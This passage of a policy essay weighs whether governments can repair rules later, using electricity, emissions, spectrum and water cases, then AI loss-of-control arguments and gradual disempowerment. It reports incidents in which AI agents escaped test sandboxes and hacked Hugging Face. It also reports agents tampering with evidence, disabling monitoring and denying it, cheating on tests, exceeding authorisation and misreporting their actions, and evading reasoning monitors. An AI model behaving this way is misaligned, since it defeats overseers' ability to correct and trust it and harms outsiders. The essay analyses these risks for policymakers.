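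Customers paid for even longer, because the state had borrowed to buy the power and added a charge to electricity bills to repay the bonds. The California Department of Water Resources' *Electric Power Fund Financial Statements* record $872 million from this charge in the year to June 2020, five years after the last contract had ended. The utilities stopped imposing it on September 30, 2020, according to a proposed ruling, *Decision Adopting the Timing and Methodology for Refund of Over-Collected Bond Charges* (Jungreis, 2021). They had collected $170.7 million too much, which meant a refund of about $6.60 for the average household. Lawsuits over the crisis were still going on.

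People did repair California's market. The emergency lasted about a year, a lasting redesign took almost nine, and customers took twenty to pay off the costs. An optimist could fairly say that the blackouts ended and the new market works. But anyone who says that such problems "can be solved as they arise" should specify whether they mean ending the emergency, redesigning the market or paying off the costs.

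### Permits, television channels and a river

The European Union's emissions trading system had a similar fault. A company in the system needs a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, so the number of permits limits total emissions. For the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, governments gave away nearly all the permits, and they had to decide how many to issue before they had reliable figures for companies' emissions. The first audited figures, published in spring 2006, showed that there were more permits than emissions. The price of a permit collapsed and was close to zero by 2007.

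This mistake had an end date, because companies couldn't carry the spare permits over into the second phase. From 2008 they could save permits for later. Then a recession cut industrial output, companies also bought cheap credits from projects abroad, and by 2013 the surplus had reached about two billion permits. The EU postponed some auctions, and in January 2019 it started a reserve that takes permits off the market when too many are in circulation. The same system had therefore made the same kind of error twice, and the second repair took around a decade. (The factories that put off cleaner equipment in the meantime can't take back what they emitted.)

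Television frequencies are the most encouraging case of repair. American broadcasters held rights to frequencies that had become more valuable for mobile phones, and the original holders had mostly received them free. In 2012 Congress authorised an auction in which stations could offer to give up their frequencies and phone companies could bid for them. When it closed in 2017, phone companies and other bidders had agreed to pay about $19.8 billion, and about $10 billion of that went to the stations that sold. The remaining stations had moved to new channels by the summer of 2020.

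The auction avoided the holdout problem that prevents a deal with three homeowners. The government could move the remaining broadcasters to other channels, so in most places it didn't need any particular station to sell and could leave out one that asked too much. Repair was also easier because the harm was slow phone service rather than blackouts, so it didn't have to be fixed within months. But the public still had to buy back, at market prices, rights it had once given away, so a bad starting assignment may make somebody rich even if it can be repaired.

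The Colorado River is the worst of the four. The Colorado River Compact of 1922 gives an upper and a lower group of states 7.5 million acre-feet of water each per year (an acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot). A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million, bringing the total to 16.5 million. The 1922 negotiators had relied on records from unusually wet years, and since 2000 the river has averaged only about 12 to 12.5 million acre-feet a year.

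People on the river could ignore the error for decades because the upper states didn't use their full share and two huge reservoirs made up the difference in dry years. The federal government declared the first official shortage on the lower river in 2021, 99 years after the compact. By then cities and farms depended on the promised water. Changing the compact requires the consent of all seven states, and some of the farmers with the oldest rights would lose the most. In 2023 the three lower states agreed to save 3 million acre-feet by the end of 2026, with the federal government paying for most of it. This delayed the problem but left the shares unchanged. The Native American tribes along the river, who had no seat at the 1922 negotiations, had long been asking for a say.

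### Would people notice if their agent did badly?

In each of these cases, somebody could eventually detect the problem from a price, a meter or a waterline. It's less clear how a person would notice that her agent had been making slightly bad deals for her all year. Two published trials of agent markets bear on this, though both involved shopping rather than noise or traffic.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a project from Microsoft and Arizona State University, built a simulated market in which one set of agents shops for customers and another sells for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's gain from a purchase was

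gain = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The value was twice the average price of what she wanted. Take a customer who wants a plate of flautas that costs $11 on average, somewhere with outdoor seating and live music. If her agent finds all of that for $10, she gains 22 − 10 = $12. If it books a place without the music, she loses $10.

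The agents did well when the market showed them the three best matches, and the best agents came close to the largest possible total gain. They did worse with ordinary search, and worse still when the list of results was longer. When the list grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Longer lists didn't produce the hoped-for wider search, because most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw.

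When several businesses made proposals, the agents also chose the first one they received in 60 to 100% of cases and hardly ever the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, so a restaurant would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food. Fake awards and reviews swayed some of the weaker models, as did instructions hidden in a restaurant's description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these manipulations.

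No people took part in this market, so it can't show whether customers would have caught the mistakes. The researchers could see the mistakes only because they had invented every menu and knew which deal was best.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the experiment Krier partly remembered in his interview, did involve people. In December 2025, 69 employees told an AI interviewer what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got $100 to spend. Their AI agents then negotiated over more than 500 items on the company's chat system, and nobody could intervene. In the version whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already had. People then brought in the actual goods.

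Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everybody had Claude Opus 4.5, then the stronger model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and nobody knew this. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, a fair amount given the median price of $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

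The participants then rated how fair their deals were on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was even. Deals by Opus scored 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, this slight preference for the better agent could easily be chance, but the results don't show that nobody could tell the difference.

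Still, these people were much better placed to notice than an ordinary customer, because they work at an AI company and saw the results of all four runs side by side. The owner of the folding bike would normally get one offer of $38 and never hear about the $65. Krier expects users to drop an agent that serves them badly, but they would first have to learn what another agent would have got them. Instructions to bargain hard also had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them.

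Both trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not accept the first offer or buy a second snowboard. But a gap between strong and weak agents could persist as long as some people can afford better agents than others. A consumer agency could make that gap visible by sending the same shopping list through ten different agents and publishing the results, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

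### Four conditions for safe delay

These cases suggest four conditions under which a government can leave a rule for later without taking much of a risk:

1. People can see the failure.
2. The damage has a limit.
3. Those who suffer the harm can still change the rule.
4. Repair is faster than harm.

The last condition matters more when harm compounds. Suppose a fault costs $1 million a month and the repair takes two years. If the monthly cost stays level, the total is $24 million. If it doubles every six months, the total is $90 million, even though the legislature works just as fast. California was closer to the second case, because each month of losses made the utilities riskier customers and their power more expensive.

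| Case | Visible? | Limited damage? | Could those harmed change the rule? | Repair faster than harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California electricity | To monitors in 1998, to everybody in 2000 | No | Yes, but San Diego's change backfired | No |
| EU permits, 2005–07 | Yes, from 2006 | Mostly, since spare permits expired | Only partly | Roughly, for the permits |
| EU permits, from 2008 | Yes | No, since companies could save them | Only partly | No |
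| Television channels | Yes | Yes | Yes, through Congress | Yes, since the harm grew slowly |
| Colorado River | Not for decades | No | Only if the states agree | No |
| Project Deal | To the experimenters | Yes, by the $100 budgets | Not during the trial | Anthropic didn't test this |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. The EU's surplus also harmed people who will live with a warmer climate, most of whom can't vote in Europe or haven't been born, so "only partly" may be generous. The Colorado's shortage was arguably visible to any hydrologist who looked, but politicians in California also did little about a failure that only specialists could see.

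Only the television channels clearly meet all four conditions, and even there the repair took eight years from the law to the last move. Ordinary repairs probably succeed far more often than this table suggests, because it lists well-known cases, and small corrections, such as a council fixing a badly set parking fee in its second year, are rarely recorded. Still, the cases show that the premise that problems can be solved as they arise can fail even in markets with human traders and no AI.

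Whoever writes the first version of a rule can make some of the conditions for later repair more likely to hold. The EU's first surplus did less lasting damage than the second mainly because its permits expired. The road-pricing city could similarly give drivers the starting right for three years, after which it would lapse unless the council renewed it. Drivers would then have to argue for keeping the right, whereas if it were permanent, residents of the poorer streets would have to find the money to buy it back.

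## Why would policy put sudden loss of control first?

Some people want governments to deal with sudden loss of control before gradual disempowerment and the design of markets, because a sudden loss could fail all four conditions for safe delay. People might not see it coming, the damage would have no clear limit, those harmed could no longer change anything, and the harm would grow faster than anyone could repair it. If the road-pricing city regrets giving drivers a three-year right to the streets, that right expires on its own, but nobody can set an end date for an AI system that has stopped obeying its operators. The case for putting sudden loss of control first depends on several claims about AI systems that are still in dispute.

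### The argument, premise by premise

1. AI systems become capable enough to resist correction.
2. Some of them pursue goals that their developers didn't intend.
3. They get an opportunity to act on those goals.
4. People can't undo the result.

All four premises have to hold. The logistics firm's runaway agents, whose copies are on rented servers, meet the second and third premises and part of the first. But if the company that owns the servers can find and delete the copies, the fourth premise fails and the city has suffered only a temporary disruption.

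The usual support for the first premise is that progress in AI may speed up further progress. The philosopher Bales (2024) explains in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* that AI tools can help people build better AI, and profits from AI can pay for more research, though he notes that diminishing returns could weaken both feedback loops. The systems also become more numerous, and people put them into phones, cars, stock markets and armies. Many systems with different strengths could cooperate, so no single machine would have to outwit humanity.

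The second premise doesn't require malice. Developers build systems that pursue goals because such systems are useful. Money, computing power and access help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire more. It also has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Bales himself guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, and he lists ways this step could fail. Training might give systems firm limits on the means they use, developers might get the goals roughly right, or language models might make it easier to convey what people want. He sets these possibilities aside without refuting them because he is asking what would follow if AI systems did gain power.

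The opportunity in the third premise can arise inside the company that builds a system, though the premise used to bring to mind systems already released to the public. OpenAI has acknowledged that the risks rise once its own staff let a model use internal code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also treats catastrophic harm as less likely from customers' use of its models than from use within the company. A government that inspects models only when they go on sale would therefore act too late for the case that worries the developers most.

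The fourth premise does most to justify special priority. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but people can eventually recover, and existential if humanity can never recover its potential. After an existential disaster, nobody can learn from the mistake and write better rules. Bales distinguishes several forms of disempowerment. AI systems might exercise illegitimate power over people, take away their capacity to build good lives, or deprive humanity of its influence over civilisation. He concludes that the most radical forms would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. So the fourth premise needs a much stronger version of the first, because a system that can evade its operator for a week is still far from being able to hold power against everyone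 permanently.

### Three reasons to act on it first

The deadline for preventing a sudden loss of control may be near, and nobody knows when it is. The evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development is mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes the model as far from able to replace the company's researchers and finds no sustained doubling of the pace of development. OpenAI has since classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first public release to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the leading American companies a few months apart and the Chinese ones generally 6 to 12 months behind, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Legislatures work more slowly. California, for example, took almost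 nine years to redesign its electricity market. Somebody who holds the "normal technology" view would reply that the speed of adoption is what counts, but a model can do damage inside a laboratory before anybody has adopted it.

A government also knows whom to hold responsible for a loss of control, because only a few companies train the most capable systems. When California sued OpenAI in late 2026, its attorney general listed 80 incidents that in his view showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI soon announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and systems from within. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, which required only its own decision. It's hard to imagine the equivalent for gradual disempowerment, because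 if ten thousand councils stop checking their pricing models, there is no defendant to sue.

This second reason is about how easily governments can act, not how bad the danger is, so it would be a poor reason to rank a minor problem first. It also weakens if the number of capable developers grows, or if companies slow down in one country but not in another.

The last reason to put sudden loss of control first is that every later reform depends on preventing it. Once people lose control of their AI systems, they can no longer correct a street fee, tax the winners or require councils to employ someone who can do the calculations, however well they designed the markets. This reason isn't decisive, because gradual disempowerment can't safely wait until the control problem is solved. Preventing loss of control requires a ministry to judge whether a developer's safety claims are sound, and it can't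 do that if its officials have handed the judgment to AI systems.

### What happened in the second half of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems, in an environment it believed was isolated. Some of the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get information that would help them with the test. OpenAI called the episode "unprecedented" (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, Associated Press). Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of halting the development of such models, took it as a warning not to make them any smarter.

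On August 26, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that OpenAI had invited to investigate, reported that about 700 agents had taken part over seven days, though it had at first looked like the work of one. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Adevărul's *Sute de agenți AI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian account of the findings. Some of them tried things that were likely to ruin their own result so that the others could learn from the failure.

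On July 19, agents also got out of their test environment into other connected systems at OpenAI, and in a separate incident agents tampered with the company's cloud environment, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*. One in five of the agents that the outside investigators examined had expressed clear interest in manipulating evidence. Agents had also cheated on tests unrelated to hacking, including one with a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the motivations of AI agents, found this cheating more worrying, because a fault that appears in several kinds of task probably isn't a quirk of the hacking tests.

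The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity in its own systems until July 19, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

The second case comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities before they are released to the public. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. The worst sequence began when an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but he refused. Another agent left notes for others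 working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them.

AISI counted 19 such actions, but most came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they aren't 19 independent warnings. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs.

AISI had made it easier for the agents to misbehave by deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters, and by not telling them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. But agents misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it. AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that the people they were writing to were real.

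In the third case, OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI had been trying to make its models less likely to give up on hard tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the resulting trade-off, in which a model that persists longer may also persist when it should stop and ask.

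In October, agents working on two ordinary programming tasks at OpenAI switched off or disrupted tools meant to detect misbehaviour, and one of them later denied it, according to TV3's *DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną*, a Lithuanian report. OpenAI was still investigating whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to avoid oversight, and said it had no convincing explanation yet. In November it disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

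Counts of such events are rising, but they are hard to interpret. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports more than 300 cases in July, almost twice June's total. The figures come from an AISI-funded monitoring project that collects users' posts on X. People use agents more than they did a year ago, and after the Hugging Face attack they probably also became more likely to post about one that ignored instructions. The count also uses "loss of control" in the broad sense.

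These cases support the four premises unequally. They leave little doubt about opportunity, which existed in several organisations that take safety seriously. They are more ambiguous about unintended goals. In the July cases, people had given the agents the goal of doing well on a test, and the agents pursued it by means that nobody wanted. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never meant. The agents did gain access and hide evidence as a means to something else, as the takeover argument predicts, but this doesn't show an ambition that would outlast the test. It therefore matters whether the October agents were overeager or tend to avoid oversight, a question OpenAI has not answered. Clearer instructions might fix overeagerness, but they might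 only hide a tendency to avoid oversight.

None of the cases was irreversible, so they give the fourth premise no direct support.

### Reasons to think the risk is low

Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low, and repeated this in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, after the July incidents. The August report behind that judgment argues in steps:

- Its models probably aren't very good at acting covertly.
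- The faults that the company knows about should do little harm.
- A severe hidden fault that affected a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely.
- Where a fault appears only in certain situations, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

This is more useful reassurance than a bare "low", because a critic can say which step she doubts. But the company is judging its own product. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, provided an outside check for METR. They worked only from the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also raised its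 rating for one lesser category, which includes models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low" after the year's incidents.

Some tests of newer models are encouraging. The security company Gray Swan measures how often models cheat to get a higher score without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra over 25 test scenarios, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers can evidently reduce this behaviour a great deal, although some haven't.

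The most obvious objection to the argument is that people contained every one of these incidents. A maintainer read the malicious code and rejected it. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military AI, describes a scale that runs from a wrong recommendation, through an unauthorised action and a failed attempt to intervene, to a system that nobody can bring back under control. It places the recent cases at the lower end, which seems right.

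OpenAI also got faster at detecting and stopping problems. In July it took days to notice that something was wrong. On September 20, when a model in training gained limited access to the internet, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. By November it had a control room that could stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. An optimist can fairly say that people are solving this problem as it arises, and much more quickly than California or the states on the Colorado River.

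### Would stronger systems also stay contained?

The reply is that containing a weaker system is little evidence that a stronger one can be contained. Suppose that safeguards stop 99% of harmful attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, about ten get through. If the system steals an answer key in each of those ten, the developer has to publish an embarrassing report. If in one of them the system makes a copy of itself that nobody can find or shut down, stopping the other attempts doesn't bring that copy back under control. The safeguards are equally effective in both cases, but the more capable system can do more with a single success. It may also succeed more often.

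AISI similarly found that, in several cases in its own incident, the margin between failure and success was "narrow" and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The maintainer was careful, but a more convincing fake identity might have fooled him, and a busier maintainer might not have looked.

There is some evidence that misbehaviour can increase from one model to the next. Mint reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. These were simulations that touched no real systems, so they don't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. Newer models also don't always behave worse, since GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests.

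Those tests also have a weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests the newer model was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The newer model's low cheating rate of 0.8% may be entirely genuine, but it would be easier to trust if the model were worse at spotting tests. OpenAI has some evidence in the other direction. It found that models more inclined to reason about how they are being judged heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, according to RBC-Ukraine's December report *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026).

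Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which weakens any simple extrapolation from this year's record, whether reassuring or alarming. The 2026 incidents don't prove that stronger systems will escape, and safeguards can improve too. The risk depends on whether safeguards improve faster than the systems they have to contain. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, thinks the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind the models' capabilities. For example, the control room can stop a model 35 seconds after an order, but somebody has to know that an order is needed.

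### How likely do experts think it is?

In September 2026, the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Hindustan Times. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published an estimate in 2021. A 2022 forecasting tournament collected estimates from AI specialists and from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The figures for the tournament and the survey are medians.

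| Source | Event | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Power-seeking AI permanently disempowers humanity | 2070 | About 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Inability to control AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 10% |
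| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | More than 10% |

Policymakers need to know the chance of a sudden and irreversible loss of control, but no row measures exactly that. Extinction excludes cases where people survive under systems they can't remove, while "inability to control" could include a gradual loss of control.

The wording of a survey question can affect the answers as much as people's beliefs do. The 2023 survey also asked about extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, and the median answer was 5%. That event includes the one in the table, so it can't be less likely, yet the median for the one in the table was 10%. The two questions went to different groups of researchers, but an estimate that can double when the question gets narrower isn't precise.

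People also disagree about the premises, and small disagreements multiply. Carlsmith broke his argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones held:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith puts 40% on two of the steps. One is that systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. The other is that this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. Someone who puts 70% on each, and agrees with Carlsmith about everything else, gets an overall estimate of about 16%. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%. Bales recounts that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, dismissed the existential threat in 2023 as "preposterously ridiculous".

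Hubinger's figure is compatible with his employer's "low" rating, because Anthropic was rating its current models with their present safeguards, while Hubinger was looking ten years ahead to systems far more capable than people. His reason was that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning such systems. A minister could accept both assessments and conclude that there is still time to act, but perhaps not very much.

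The Indian Express opinion piece *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* doubts all such numbers, because nobody has an empirical method for calculating the danger from an intelligence that doesn't exist yet, and because many of those who issue warnings have a commercial interest in the rules. It still argues that one can support precautions without accepting the prediction. This argument works well for easy precautions, such as checking that somebody can really switch a system off, which is worth doing whether the risk is 10% or 0.4%. It works less well for those that sacrifice more, such as delaying a useful model for years, because a government then has to decide how large it thinks the risk is.

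## How could people lose influence without any AI seizing power?

Gradual disempowerment, unlike a sudden loss of control, doesn't require an AI system that resists correction. Kulveit and colleagues trace people's present influence to two sources. People deliberately steer economies, states and cultures by voting, striking or refusing to buy. These institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, which limits how badly they can neglect people. As David Duvenaud, a co-author, said in an interview with Rob Wiblin (2025), "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." This need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

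### Work and spending

In the United States, pay for work has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Firms depend on people as both workers and customers, so they can't ignore what people want. If AI systems did the work, consumers would lose the wages they spend, and firms would have less reason to make what consumers want.

A firm might prefer to keep its people, but competition makes that expensive. If a manager checks every purchase, the firm acts more slowly than a rival that lets software decide. A new accountant needs years of training, while another copy of a program needs only computing power. Employers also pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for human staff, and few similar obligations apply to AI. The expectation of automation can reduce people's skills before the technology works. A student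 who thinks that machines will soon translate everything doesn't learn to translate, so ten years later fewer translators can compete with the machines, however well the machines work.

People could lose influence even as they get richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 and people's spending directs 70 of it. The economy then grows to 2,000, while people's spending doubles to 140. They can buy twice as much, but they direct only 7% of the economy instead of 70%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because they have to compete with the other 93% of the economy for land and energy. Wages may not fall early enough to serve as a warning. In one simplified path in the paper, they rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

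In the interview, Wiblin objected that if people own the AI systems, they will receive the profits and end up richer and more powerful than ever. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison is imperfect, because an aristocrat had to recognise a promising cotton mill, whereas anybody with savings can now buy a fund that holds shares in every large company. But most people have little in savings, and shares are worth something only as long as a state enforces the owner's claim.

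### Taxes, soldiers and laws

States have needed their citizens too. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for taxes and troops pushed them to govern more responsively. A ruler who wants a productive economy and a motivated army has reasons to run schools and extend rights, even if he cares little for the people who benefit.

Dictators also depend on people who can refuse an order. When hard-liners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, members of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. An automated police force under its operator's control wouldn't refuse, and it could spot a protest while the organisers were still planning it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, warns that an obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders "wear the state like an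 exoskeleton". In that scenario, a few people gain power at everyone else's expense.

The leaders may not keep that power either. If a minister asks an AI system which law to pass, how to write it and what the existing law means, she still signs the result but decides less and less of what it says. Duvenaud compares such leaders to kings who owned everything and ended up as figureheads. Citizens would have a similar problem if statutes became so complicated that nobody could understand them without an AI system.

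Citizens can also lose the ability to reach their government long before it stops needing them. *Sociopolitical Risks of AI* (2026) gives the example of a million coherent, rule-abiding submissions that overwhelm a public agency. This could happen without further progress in AI. The agency may still employ the same people to read letters, but they can't find a resident's letter about a street that floods every spring.

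### Does a state with other income ignore its people?

Some governments already depend less on their citizens because they have other income, such as oil revenue. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. A government that needs taxes has to keep taxpayers productive and reasonably cooperative. One with oil can keep taxes low, pay the army and the elite for their loyalty, and worry less about everybody else. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI profits to have a similar effect.

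Drago and Laine (2025) develop this comparison in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. Oil-rich countries often do worse for ordinary people than their wealth would suggest, and they argue that states and companies that earn their money from AI would likewise get little return from investing in people. Laine had made part of the argument earlier in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. His main concern there was that society as a whole would have less reason to care about people and that those already in power would be harder to displace, though many readers took the essay to be about inequality between rich and poor.

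The comparison with oil rests on mixed evidence. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that these countries may differ from others in many ways besides oil, so they followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. They found no general tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appears from the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep most of the profits. If they're right, oil's effect on democracy depends a good deal on who collects the profits.

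The kind of government in place when the money arrives also matters. Norway was a stable democracy with high taxes before it found oil, and it still is. A comment on the online announcement of *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who wrote that economies and institutions shape each other. That gives some hope to a democracy that prepares early. But Norway is a weak test of the argument about AI, because most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and no oil state has ever been able to do without people altogether.

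The small Gulf monarchies might be a better guide. Qatar and Kuwait give their citizens generous benefits but limited political power, so a government can apparently treat people well for decades without depending much on their taxes. This supports the claim that people would lose influence, but not the idea that poverty must soon follow. The governments do need their many foreign workers, yet these workers have even less say than the citizens. Being needed evidently isn't enough to give people influence when a government can deport and replace them.

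### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a competition between ideas, practices and values. A recipe or a way of settling quarrels spreads partly because it helps the people who adopt it. Harmful ideas spread too, but they have needed people to keep them going, which limits the damage. For example, the Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids its members to have children, have almost died out. This limit might not apply to an idea that AI systems can write, recommend and pass on to each other.

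People could lose influence without anyone forcing them to. AI systems have endless patience, so people may prefer them as tutors, therapists or partners. Once friends arrange their social lives through such systems, avoiding them gets lonely. People would also have less time to learn to resist new forms of manipulation. Society took decades to become wary of spam and addictive social media, and AI could test new variants of a message much faster.

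The paper's early example is a chatbot persona called Sydney. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became moody, defensive or hostile and called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the texts ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then take on the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it's only a partial example because people spread it themselves, presumably finding it funny or creepy. But it shows that models can preserve and reproduce behaviour that nobody wanted to keep.

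Human culture could flourish in such a world and still have less influence. Kulveit and colleagues mention the Indigenous cultures of North America, which in some ways produce more art and reach more people than ever but have little influence on the states around them. They concede that the milder version of an AI-dominated culture is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people could no longer change its direction if it became bad.

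### Why the other institutions might not help

The state could tax AI companies, and voters could insist that it does. So a loss in one area might set off a correction in another. Here is how that could fail in the road-pricing city:

1. The delivery firms replace their drivers. The drivers go on strike, but the parcels still arrive.
2. The drivers turn to the council. By now it gets much of its revenue from the firms, which could move their depots to the next city.
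3. The council pays the drivers a monthly income instead. This solves their money problem, but the drivers used to support the council with their taxes and now depend on it for their rent. If they oppose its next decision, they are arguing with the body that pays them.
4. They try to win over their neighbours. The neighbours get their news from assistants that the same firms supply, and parcels have never been cheaper.

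In the third step, the council solves an economic problem by creating a political one. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. They add that links between institutions can carry harmful influence as easily as helpful influence. The tobacco industry, for instance, used its money for decades to sway governments and public attitudes.

However, if these links transmit changes whether or not people want them, they can also transmit corrections, as when public opinion turned against smoking and governments restricted it. Losses build on each other only if something pushes all three institutions in the same direction, and Kulveit and colleagues think competition does. A company that keeps its human staff loses customers, a country that keeps its human officials falls behind its rivals, and a person who avoids AI misses out.

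A common cause could make it much more likely that people lose control of the economy, the state and culture together. Suppose the chance of losing control of each is 20%. If the three losses are independent, the chance of all three happening is only 0.8%. If one cause drives them all, it could be as high as 20%. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect a common cause but don't estimate how strong it is.

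### A committee that gradually loses its vote

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, try to make this kind of loss measurable. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter between them, and minimal if it needs every one of them to do so. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways in which AI can reduce people's power:

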